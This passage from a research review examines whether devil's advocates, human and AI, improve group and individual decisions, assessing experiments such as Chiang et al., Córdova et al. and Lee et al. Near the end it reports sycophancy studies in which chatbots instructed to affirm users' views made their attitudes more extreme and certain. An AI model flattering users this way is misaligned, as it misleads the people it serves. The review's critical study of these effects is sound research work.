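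Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's real opinion matters. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted dissent in every group that had a dissenter. In one version she dissented without being a devil's advocate. In the others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the dissenter who was not a devil's advocate led them to produce more solutions and to score higher on a measure of creativity that combined quantity and quality. What the group knew about the devil's advocate's opinion made no difference.

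Sensible discounting doesn't easily explain this result. If listeners had discounted the advocate only because her role hid her opinion, she should have done as well as the sincere dissenter once everyone knew she believed her case. But asking her to play the part was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that a role-player doesn't show the courage of a real dissenter, and that people engage differently with someone they have no hope of persuading. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

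Both experiments show that sincere dissent broadens people's thinking, but because neither task had a correct answer, they can't show whether it improves decisions. Participants saw only text, as they would in a conversation with a chatbot, so a role-player's unconvincing voice or manner can't account for the results.

### Groups whose members already disagree

An organization can put people who disagree in the same group instead of assigning a critic. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared the two approaches with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favored the same option beforehand, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group sought information supporting the option it already favored.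 Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was part of the explanation, presumably because people who are sure of their choice see less reason to look for unwelcome facts.

Genuine dissent and a devil's advocate may work better together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups that disagreed beforehand and also had a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing course of action. The devil's advocate may make it easier for members with real doubts to speak up. Persisting is sometimes the right decision, though, so less persistence doesn't always mean better decisions.

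The task in the 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had a correct answer. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. This is called a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining what they know.

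Students studied their facts and picked a favorite, and the researchers then formed groups according to those picks.

| Members' views before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favored the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Favored different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one favored the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Any, but every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

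The rise from 7% to 26% is the most interesting result because nobody in those groups started out right, so they can't have improved by deferring to a member who knew the answer. But the evidence for this effect is not strong (p = 0.044), and nearly three quarters of these groups still chose wrongly. It made no difference whether all three members disagreed or only one dissented.

Videotapes of the discussions suggest that disagreement helped by making groups discuss the candidates more thoroughly. A group that agrees from the start can decide by comparing preferences, and one group chose its pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups with dissent talked for longer than groups without it (about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15) and mentioned more of the available facts (71%, compared with 54%). They also divided their attention more evenly between facts that everyone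 had seen and facts that only one member knew. As a result, they talked more about the best candidate, and this statistically accounted for their better decisions.

An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, published in 1985, found no such benefit. Groups meant to contain two opposing factions solved the problem 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups meant to agree. But Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and by a later count, members' preferences matched the plan in at most 15 of 57 groups.

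Results for disagreement among real executives are less encouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) combined data from 78 articles on differences of opinion about strategy and concluded that firms had not yet gained value from their top managers' differing views. Unlike students who argue about a pilot for half an hour, members of lasting teams have to keep working together. Dissent can cause resentment in these teams, and people often keep their objections to themselves.

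### Arguing against oneself

People can also act as their own critics. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Readers in such experiments tend to find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did not help, but the bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The experiment measured even-handedness, not whether participants reached the truth about deterrence.

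Another technique is to imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein turned this into a group exercise, the premortem. *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, compared explanations of events that people treated as certain or uncertain, and as past or future. Certainty made the explanations longer and richer in concrete events, while placing the event in the past or future made little difference. In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein credited the three researchers with finding that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but their paper did not test whether people's reasons were correct.

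Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. Participants judged a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and those who did a premortem lost more confidence in it than those who listed pros and cons or only cons. Losing confidence is an improvement only if participants were too confident to begin with, and the experiment couldn't show whether they were because it provided no outcome to compare their confidence with.

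In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this comes close to real dissent because the writers have to take the opposing case seriously. However, this is only one company, and there is no comparison to show what the memos contribute.

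### More reasons without more accuracy

Thinking of more reasons is only weakly linked to giving better answers. Collins's *Improving deliberation* reproduces an account of a forecasting experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek. Small groups of undergraduates predicted the next month's sales at a campus store. Some groups then listed every reason they could think of why sales might be higher or lower than the average of their first guesses. Their revised forecasts had 1.3% less error than that average, compared with 0.8% less for groups that talked until they agreed. The best individual forecasters beat the average by 11.6%, so most of the possible improvement would have come from identifying them.

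Other groups in the same experiment chose one member to decide for them, and often chose well. But after the discussion these members tended to move toward the group's average, which raised their error by 8.5%. As with harmful reversals, listening to others poses the greatest risk to people who start out more accurate than those around them. The experiment was very small, and sales forecasts may not resemble other decisions.

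Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that in several other hidden-profile experiments, groups discussed more information but didn't make significantly better decisions. They suspect that to decide better, a group must also discuss information less selectively, giving more time to facts that count against the option it favors.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009), people guessed the dates of historical events, then assumed their guess was wrong, thought about why, and guessed again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess, and the gain was larger than when people just guessed twice. Averaging keeps part of the first answer, which limits the damage when the self-criticism is mistaken.

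### Predictions for a machine critic

An AI critic doesn't have the kind of sincere view that a human dissenter reveals, and it has no standing in the group to lose. The effect we should expect it to have, based on the human experiments, therefore depends on why sincere dissent works.

If people respond badly to any critic who is playing a role, objections they asked a chatbot to make should lead them to bolster their initial view. The same objections should prompt more balanced thinking if people learn that nobody told the chatbot which side to take. Researchers can test this by giving all participants the same text and varying only the explanation of where it came from.

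If a dissenter's courage matters most, even unprompted disagreement from an AI should have little effect, because the AI risks nothing by disagreeing. But if people think harder when they have some hope of persuading the critic, a chatbot that concedes good points should work better than one instructed to hold its position, whether or not anyone assigned its side.

The hidden-profile results suggest that sincerity may not be essential. If so, an AI critic should improve decisions when it gets people to discuss facts they would otherwise have left out, and should help most when it argues for the right option. It could do harm if it has only the facts that everyone in the group already knows. In the pilot experiment, the facts known to everyone included one good point and three bad ones about the best candidate, and four good points and no bad ones about each rival. A chatbot with only those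 facts would probably have objected most strongly to the best candidate.

If Greitemeyer and colleagues' result carries over to AI, an AI critic should also help divided groups more than unanimous ones. The AI has no standing to lose, so it can raise an unpopular objection as often as necessary, and a member who privately agrees can then support it at less personal risk. In a unanimous group nobody has such doubts, so the AI's objections are more likely to lengthen the list of reasons without changing the decision.

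## Experiments with AI devil's advocates in groups

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was the first major test of a chatbot as a group's devil's advocate. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so the experiment is outdated as a measure of what AI can do. Its design is still useful because it varied what the chatbot objected to and whether the chatbot could reply.

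### Challenging a prediction model

Groups of three strangers met in an online chat and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. An AI model called RiskComp also made a prediction for every defendant, and in most groups a chatbot playing devil's advocate joined the discussion. In all, 350 people finished the experiment in 120 groups, some of which had lost a member.

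The researchers deliberately made RiskComp flawed by training it on real court records that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offenses. Each group then judged eight defendants, two of them from the excluded category. RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time on the pool of excluded defendants and 62.5% of the time on the others, so a group that always followed it would have averaged about 56%. But participants had practiced only on the kinds of defendant included in its training data, where RiskComp was right 75% of the time, which gave them reason to trust it too much.

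Each person made a prediction alone, saw RiskComp's, discussed the case and then voted, and the majority decided. In 24 control groups, people discussed the case without an advocate. The other groups had one of four advocates:

| What the advocate objected to | Three short critiques at the start | Replies throughout the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | 28 groups | 28 groups |
| The majority's first opinion | 23 groups | 17 groups |

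The interactive advocates replied only to analysis that agreed with the position they had to challenge. GPT-3.5 first classified each message as analysis of the case, a question to the group or neither. If the message was analysis, GPT-3.5 then judged whether it agreed with that position. If it did, the advocate wrote a sentence or two disputing the reasoning. An advocate assigned to challenge RiskComp would therefore not argue with a participant who already doubted it.

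Because each prediction was a yes or a no, the two kinds of advocate often argued for the same side. If most of the group agreed with RiskComp, both argued for the opposite answer. They took different sides only when the majority disagreed with RiskComp.

Only the interactive advocate that challenged RiskComp raised accuracy significantly above that of the control groups, by 0.135 standardized units (p = .047). One unit is the standard deviation of groups' results on the same defendant, which is at most about 50 percentage points when each answer is either right or wrong. The gain was therefore probably no more than 7 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction for every two groups over eight defendants.

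The evidence for even this small gain is weak. Chiang and colleagues compared four advocates with the control on three outcomes, and one p-value just under .05 among twelve comparisons could easily be chance. They also did not show that interactivity caused the gain. When they compared the four advocates with each other, replying throughout made no significant difference to accuracy, and objecting to RiskComp had only a marginal advantage (p = .064). Only 17 groups faced an interactive advocate against the majority, so they could also have missed a modest benefit from that advocate.

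The gain came mainly in cases with familiar defendants, where RiskComp was more often right than wrong. In cases with unfamiliar defendants, where groups most needed a warning, the advocate did not reliably reduce overreliance. The researchers gave the advocate RiskComp's prediction but no information about how they had trained RiskComp, so the advocate could not identify which predictions deserved more doubt. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving future advocates that information, which would make them more like a tool that flags likely errors.

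Groups that had argued with the interactive advocate against RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance the lowest of any condition, at 4.11 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control groups did (3.82 compared with 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. The members may also have noticed how hard the cases were, which would make their lower ratings more realistic.

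Their discussions ran about 200 words longer than the control groups'. In the chat logs, interactive advocates asked people to state their assumptions and corrected misreadings, reminding one group that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile. They also repeated themselves and kept asking about facts that nobody had. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, which is the main reason not to treat the 2024 result as an estimate of what AI advocates can do.

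### The hidden-profile task

Whether a defendant reoffends depends partly on chance, so a group can reason well and still predict wrongly. The hidden-profile task, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used in their pilot experiment, avoids this problem because the group's combined facts determine which option is best.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a version small enough to show in full. Three people choose a professor from three candidates. The right choice is the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings on ten criteria. Everyone sees the ratings on the same four criteria, and each person also sees the ratings on two criteria that nobody else sees. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each person can see.

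| Who is looking | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, from the shared facts alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each participant starts with a different favorite, and only Participant 1 favors A, the right candidate. Sharing only some of the facts can weaken that support. If Participant 2 mentions B's two private strengths and nobody reveals anything else, Participant 1 sees A and B tied at three and no longer has a reason to prefer A.

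### An advocate bundled with summaries and nudges

Córdova and colleagues gave this task to 138 groups of strangers, 414 people in all. A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, each member had an AI assistant whose messages nobody else saw. The rest had one assistant that wrote to the whole group.

When someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment: summarizing the discussion, nudging a quiet member or playing devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, the assistant sent that intervention as a message. Quick agreement without objections raised the score for devil's advocacy, and existing disagreement lowered it. As devil's advocate, the assistant named the candidate the group was settling on and picked a rival to argue for. It had access to the names of the criteria and what people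 had typed, but not to the ratings.

Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached a correct consensus. With private assistants, 26 of 46 groups did (56.5%), as did 26 of 46 with a shared assistant (p = .022 for each). This improvement is much larger than the one Chiang and colleagues found, and the evidence for it is stronger.

However, this is the combined effect of the summaries, nudges and devil's advocate messages, and nobody knows how much the devil's advocate contributed. Almost every participant with an AI assistant received a summary, while devil's advocate messages reached 56% of those with private assistants and 76% of those with a shared one. No groups were given an assistant that only summarized and nudged, or one that only played devil's advocate. Comparing the groups where the devil's advocate spoke with those where it didn't wouldn't isolate its effect, because it was designed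 to speak in groups that were agreeing too fast.

A group counted as correct, and its members earned a bonus, only if all three voted for A. The odds of a unanimous vote for *any* candidate were more than four times as high in groups with AI, and these groups sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. So part of the improvement may come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one in favor of A. The devil's advocate probably didn't cause this part of the improvement, because a devil's advocate is supposed to slow agreement down.

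Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had good reason to choose A by the end, given everything they had seen. All three members did in 15 groups without AI, 12 with private assistants and 19 with a shared one. If the groups with AI had turned this knowledge into correct votes at the same rate as the groups without it, about 15 groups with private assistants and 17 with a shared one would have succeeded, by a calculation from the published counts. Both figures are well short of the actual 26.

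Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how groups used their facts rather than from how many they shared. These counts are small, however, and some are puzzling. In 11 groups with AI, no member had good reason to prefer A by the end, yet six of those groups chose A unanimously. Some of these successes may be due to luck, or to remarks too vague for the researchers to count as facts.

The researchers also dropped 48 groups, about a quarter of the total, mostly because somebody failed to vote. They had registered this exclusion rule in advance, but it could still bias the comparison if the AI's messages affected who gave up.

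### More facts without better choices

A larger hidden-profile experiment found no improvement in decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,475 people in 281 five-member groups, each choosing a city to host a sporting event. Groups had either no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI facilitator, which was not instructed to object to anything, wrote to the group every 90 seconds, asking quiet members by name what they knew and keeping track of pros and cons.

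GPT-4o got people to share more. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and all five members contributed a fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without help. But only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the reminder. These differences in how often groups chose the best city could easily be due to chance.

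The groups failed largely because they didn't use the information they had shared. If every group had added up the good and bad points it mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city, as would 60% of those without help. So the extra facts barely changed which city had the best total, and most groups whose points favored the best city didn't choose it. In a statistical model of their choices, a point about the city everyone initially favored counted for almost twice as much as a point about the best city.

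The experiments differ in too many ways to credit the devil's advocate for the better result in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, even though overvaluing an early favorite is the mistake a devil's advocate should correct. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and messages timed to the conversation. The most important difference is that they gave the three members different favorites, one of them correct, while Alsobay and colleagues arranged the facts so that all five members would favor the same wrong city. In the pilot experiment, groups did far better when one member favored the right candidate from the start.

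A direct test would give Córdova and colleagues' assistant to groups whose members all start out favoring the wrong option, and turn off its devil's advocate in half of the groups. An advocate should matter most in these groups, since no member has a reason to argue for the right option.

### Dividing money between charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied group decisions with no right answer. Across two studies, 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. The first study compared AI models from three companies. The second, with 675 people, compared discussions without AI to discussions with one of two facilitators running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

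One of these facilitators mainly summarized. The other watched for a list of common failures in group discussion and tried to correct them. It stepped in most often when people agreed too early or gave no reasons. This makes it the closest thing in these studies to a devil's advocate, though it asked questions more than it argued.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was the main outcome. Median agreement was already 91 on a 100-point scale after the first discussion. The payment rule also gave groups a reason to dismiss objections, because groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI critic can improve a group's reasoning.

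The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups allocated 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women with the facilitator that watched for failures, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarized (p < .001). The researchers had not planned this analysis, which covered nine charities, but the difference would remain significant after correcting for nine comparisons. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the AI gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them when it restated the group's ideas. There was no correct allocation, so we can't tell whether the change was an improvement, but it shows that an AI can influence a decision without arguing for any side.

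People spoke slightly less when the AI facilitator was there, and the balance between talkative and quiet members didn't change. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. Their impressions were as unreliable as those of Chiang and colleagues' participants, but erred in the AI's favor.

### Groups with unequal power

People in real groups often stay silent because they fear the consequences of disagreeing with a boss. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) recreated this pressure with 48 Koreans in groups of four. They assigned three people in each group to be seniors and one to be a junior, and said that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, though everyone was actually paid the same. The groups discussed business decisions, such as whom to promote. The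 seniors' instructions stressed stability and the junior's stressed bold results, so the junior usually preferred a riskier option.

Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a gentle counterargument to the majority view about every eight messages. With the AI, both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the discussion (5.55 vs. 5.10 out of 7 overall) and with the decision (5.89 vs. 5.31). Psychological safety, meaning how safe people feel to disagree, also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

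One junior participant said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." This fits the idea that an AI can make dissenters feel less alone by raising an unpopular objection first. Some senior participants, though, paid less attention to the AI as the discussion went on.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), from the same research group, proposed letting a junior member write privately to the AI, which would rephrase the objection and post it as its own. The seniors would hear the junior's view without knowing whose it was, and the junior would feel safer. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. The AI made its own counterarguments in every group, and in half of them it also passed on the junior's messages as if they were its own.

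Disguising juniors' views as the AI's own had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. In a manuscript of the study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, juniors whose views the AI paraphrased rated their psychological safety at an average of 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for juniors in discussions without AI. They also felt more marginalized and less satisfied with the decision. When the AI gave only its own counterarguments, juniors' psychological safety did not change, and they were more satisfied.

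In interviews, seniors explained why the relayed messages had failed. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The seniors didn't know that some of the AI's messages relayed a junior colleague's opinion, and the juniors watched their groups dismiss their views. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a follow-up on the same experiment, describes this as a double loss, in which the juniors got no credit for their views and the group discounted those views as machine output. Juniors also had to write to the AI while following the main chat, and the discussion might have moved on while they waited for the AI's next turn.

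These findings rest on very few people, with only 12 juniors for each version of the AI. The two experiments also don't provide independent evidence about counterarguments. Juniors who heard counterarguments have the same average safety score (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers, so the 96 people in the second experiment almost certainly include the 48 from the first.

The evidence that paraphrasing increased juniors' participation is also weak. They sent no more messages than without AI. They typed somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Counterarguments alone didn't lead juniors to write more either, so the better atmosphere produced no measurable increase in dissent.

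Final decisions matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time, so the juniors rarely got their way. This doesn't show that the groups decided badly, because the options had no correct ranking. One junior said that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to decide without the AI.

### Target, timing and interactivity

The experiments differ in most of the features that might determine whether an AI critic helps.

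| Study | What the AI challenged | When it spoke | Right answer? | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | A model's prediction or the majority's opinion | At the start, or in reply to members who agreed with its target | Yes | Small gain in accuracy with one of four advocates |
| Córdova and colleagues | An early consensus (alongside summaries and nudges) | When GPT-5 judged that it would help | Yes | Correct consensus rose from 33% to 57% |
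| Alsobay and colleagues | Nothing | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | Yes | No detectable change |
| Parisi and colleagues | Hasty or unexplained agreement (one facilitator) | About once a minute | No | Money shifted between some charities |
| Lee and colleagues, 48 and 96 people | The seniors' opinion | After about eight messages | No | Seniors' preference usually won |

Only Chiang and colleagues compared different targets for the advocate within one experiment. Their results tend to favor challenging a machine's prediction over challenging the group's own opinion, which makes sense if people find it easier to abandon advice than a view they have already stated. Discussions were also shorter when the interactive advocate challenged the majority. But Córdova and colleagues' assistant challenged the group's own emerging choice, and accuracy rose. That assistant combined the advocate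 with other features, and without knowing what the advocate contributed, we can't tell whether the two results conflict.

These experiments don't show whether objections improve accuracy more when the AI waits for a reason to speak than when it speaks on a fixed schedule. Both gains in accuracy came from systems that waited, but the systems on a fixed schedule either raised no objections or worked on questions without a right answer. The best evidence against fixed schedules is that people dislike them. Juniors complained about waiting for the AI's turn, and many of Parisi and colleagues' participants wanted the facilitator that summarized to interrupt less.

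Interactivity has even less support as an explanation. Chiang and colleagues' participants rated advocates that replied throughout the discussion as more collaborative and of higher quality than advocates that only asked three questions at the start, but accuracy wasn't significantly higher with them. All of the later systems could respond to the conversation, so they provide no comparison with non-interactive advocates.

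Lee and colleagues' task had no right answer, so they had to rely mainly on how people felt, and people responded well to the AI's counterarguments. Chiang and colleagues' task had right answers, so they could measure accuracy, and they found that the most accurate groups felt worst about their performance. The style of criticism may explain some of this difference, and a gentler style may be more pleasant without being more useful. Lee and colleagues' AI acknowledged the other side before asking a question and then stayed quiet for several messages, while Chiang and colleagues' advocate could dispute every message that agreed with RiskComp.

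None of these experiments tested whether groups respond differently to assigned and sincere objections from an AI. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate would join them, so everyone knew that its objections were assigned. The paraphrased messages in Lee and colleagues' second experiment came closer, because they expressed an opinion that somebody in the group actually favored, but the seniors had no way of knowing this. In the human experiments, sincere dissent worked when listeners believed that the dissenter meant it, and an AI speaking for a hidden colleague gives listeners no reason to believe that its objections are sincere.

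## Experiments in which an AI disagrees with one person

Someone who argues with a chatbot in private has no colleagues to back it up or dismiss it. Many private questions are personal, moral or political and have no clearly correct answer. On these questions, researchers measure whether people lose confidence, whether they change sides and what they think of the AI afterwards, because they can't count corrections and harmful reversals. When a question does have a right answer, the AI's advice can be wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, found that people with access to wrong AI advice were correct about a third as often as people without AI.

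### Four reactions to disagreement

Suppose the woman with the startup plan is 80% sure that she should leave her job, and a chatbot tells her to stay. If she discounts the reply, giving it little or no weight, she remains near 80%. If she drops to 65%, she is less confident but makes the same choice. If she drops to 40%, she has reversed her decision. A rise to 88% may be backfire, but only a comparison with a control group could confirm it.

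To tell whether people discounted the AI's challenge or lost confidence in their own answer, researchers need confidence ratings from before and after the challenge. Even then, group averages can mislead. If average confidence falls by two points, everyone's confidence may have fallen slightly, or one person in ten may have dropped 20 points while the rest ignored the AI.

Discounting is the hardest of the four to interpret, because an unchanged rating could come from someone who skipped the argument, misread it, or thought about it carefully and found it weak.

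### Whether disagreement lowers confidence

Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found in a study of 482 US adults that agreement from an AI raised people's confidence, but disagreement did not significantly lower it. People seem to have discounted the disagreement, although their confidence may have dropped by too little for the experiment to detect.

Larger experiments did find a drop. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political issues with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In it, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the participant's view in one group,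 and to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives in another. A third group talked with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, switched to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, also used Claude and Gemini.

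*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that when an AI disagreed with people, their attitudes became 2.28 points less extreme (closer to neutral) compared with the control group. When the AI agreed, extremity rose by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04 points.

According to the abstract of the preprint's first version, which Naveed and Fain still cited in November 2026, disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty. Hedrih repeats this. Iyer gives a figure for the fall in extremity but none for certainty, so the size of the reported fall in certainty is less clear.

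The two sets of experiments may not conflict. Rathje and colleagues' experiments had a combined sample almost seven times as large as that of Atamer and colleagues' study. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with otherwise similar designs the combined experiments could detect an effect about two fifths as large. If disagreement lowers confidence by only a couple of points, a study of 482 people could easily miss it. The questions also differed, and people may react differently to a challenge about gun control than to one about their own lives.

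The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues helps explain why people's attitudes changed. The researchers tested two versions of both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbots, one that supplied facts and one that only validated or challenged the participant. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who heard agreement ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who heard disagreement. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots supplied none. So the one-sided facts seem to have shifted attitudes, while validation or challenge alone seems to have had little effect.

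### Reversals on moral dilemmas

In some experiments, people change sides quite often. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the switch version, the participant can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

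Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), with no neutral option. They also rated their confidence and the difficulty of the judgment. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. Participants read this case aloud and judged the sacrifice again. The researchers had recorded the videos in advance, so everyone on the same side of a dilemma saw the same argument and nobody could reply to it.

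| | Younger adults | Older adults | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed on the switch dilemma | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Reversed on the footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Tamura and colleagues expected more reversals on the switch dilemma, because people tend to react to the footbridge dilemma with strong emotion and emotional judgments often resist argument. Reversals did not differ significantly between the dilemmas or between age groups (p = .08), though older adults' ratings moved significantly further on the switch dilemma.

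A reversal can be as small as one step on the scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" (3) to "somewhat appropriate" (4). Tamura and colleagues point out that people typically give other people's advice a weight of only 20% to 30%, and suggest that reversal rates above 30% are notable by comparison. But the weight measures how far people move toward the advice, while the reversal rate measures how often they cross the middle of the scale. If someone starts at 3 and takes the AI to be arguing for 6, giving its view a 30% weight moves her to 3.9. She would round this to 4, which counts as a reversal. Someone who starts at 1 and gives the AI the same weight reaches only 2.5. People near the middle of the scale can therefore reverse often even if they give the AI's advice no more weight than they typically give other people's.

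In both dilemmas, participants who found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Low confidence predicted reversal only in the switch dilemma. General trust in AI and earlier use of chatbots did not predict reversal in either dilemma, so the researchers concluded that people were influenced by the argument rather than by their attitude toward AI.

Ideal reasoners would also reverse their answers more often when unsure, so this pattern doesn't show that unsure people are gullible. Suppose an objection is twice as likely if a view is wrong as if it is right. It should lower a person's confidence from 60% to 43%, which reverses their answer, but from 90% only to 82%. Unsure people may also change their answers more often when nobody challenges them. The study had no group that reconsidered without a challenge from the AI, so it can't show how many reversals the AI caused.

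The age difference is puzzling because the older adults were more confident in their judgments to begin with. One possible explanation is unfamiliarity with chatbots, which only 12% of the older adults had ever used, compared with 84% of the younger adults. Chatbot use didn't itself predict reversal, but it was so closely tied to age that the study can't separate their effects. Another possible explanation is that most participants at first approved of pulling the switch and so read an argument against sacrificing someone. Earlier research suggests that older adults give more weight to moral rules against doing so.

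Older adults who reversed their judgment on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. The researchers found no such pattern among younger adults or on the switch dilemma. They suggest that people who find it hard to defend a judgment may accept an argument that seems good enough, which would be close to outsourcing their judgment, but they acknowledge that reasonable belief updating would look the same in their data. The study was not preregistered.

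Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had prepared arguments for both sides and that ChatGPT had not judged the participants to be wrong. Until then, many may have mistaken the assigned objection for ChatGPT's own judgment, which may explain some of the reversals.

### The effects of detail and tone

Wu and colleagues tested which features of an AI's answer lead people to change their minds. In their preregistered experiment, 304 Americans each rated 12 factual claims and 12 contested opinions before and after reading an AI answer about each one. The opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. The AI was always right about the factual claims and opposed the participant half the time on the opinions.

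The researchers randomly varied the answers' level of detail and tone. Detailed answers contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

More detailed answers led more people to switch sides and moved beliefs further. Beliefs moved toward the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Neutral answers also led more people to switch sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic answers did not lead to significantly more switches than hedged ones. An emphatic tone may therefore change how confident people are without getting many of them to switch sides. The analysis compared neutral and emphatic answers only with hedged ones, so it is weaker evidence that neutral answers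 are more persuasive than emphatic ones.

Relevant, true details are additional evidence, so it is sensible to respond to them. Tone is useful only if a confident AI is right more often than a hesitant one. In this experiment, tone was no guide to accuracy, because the researchers had rewritten the same content in different tones. On the factual claims, participants who gave less weight to hedged answers were giving less weight to correct answers.

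The AI disagreed with people in about 43% of cases. The published shares of responses suggest that people switched to its side in roughly 48% of those cases, softened without switching in another 21%, and stayed put or moved further from its position in the remaining 31%. These figures combine facts with opinions. The results for opinions alone imply that people switched in between 30% and 50% of the cases where the AI opposed them, a range that includes the reversal rates in Tamura and colleagues' study. People who began with strong beliefs moved less here too.

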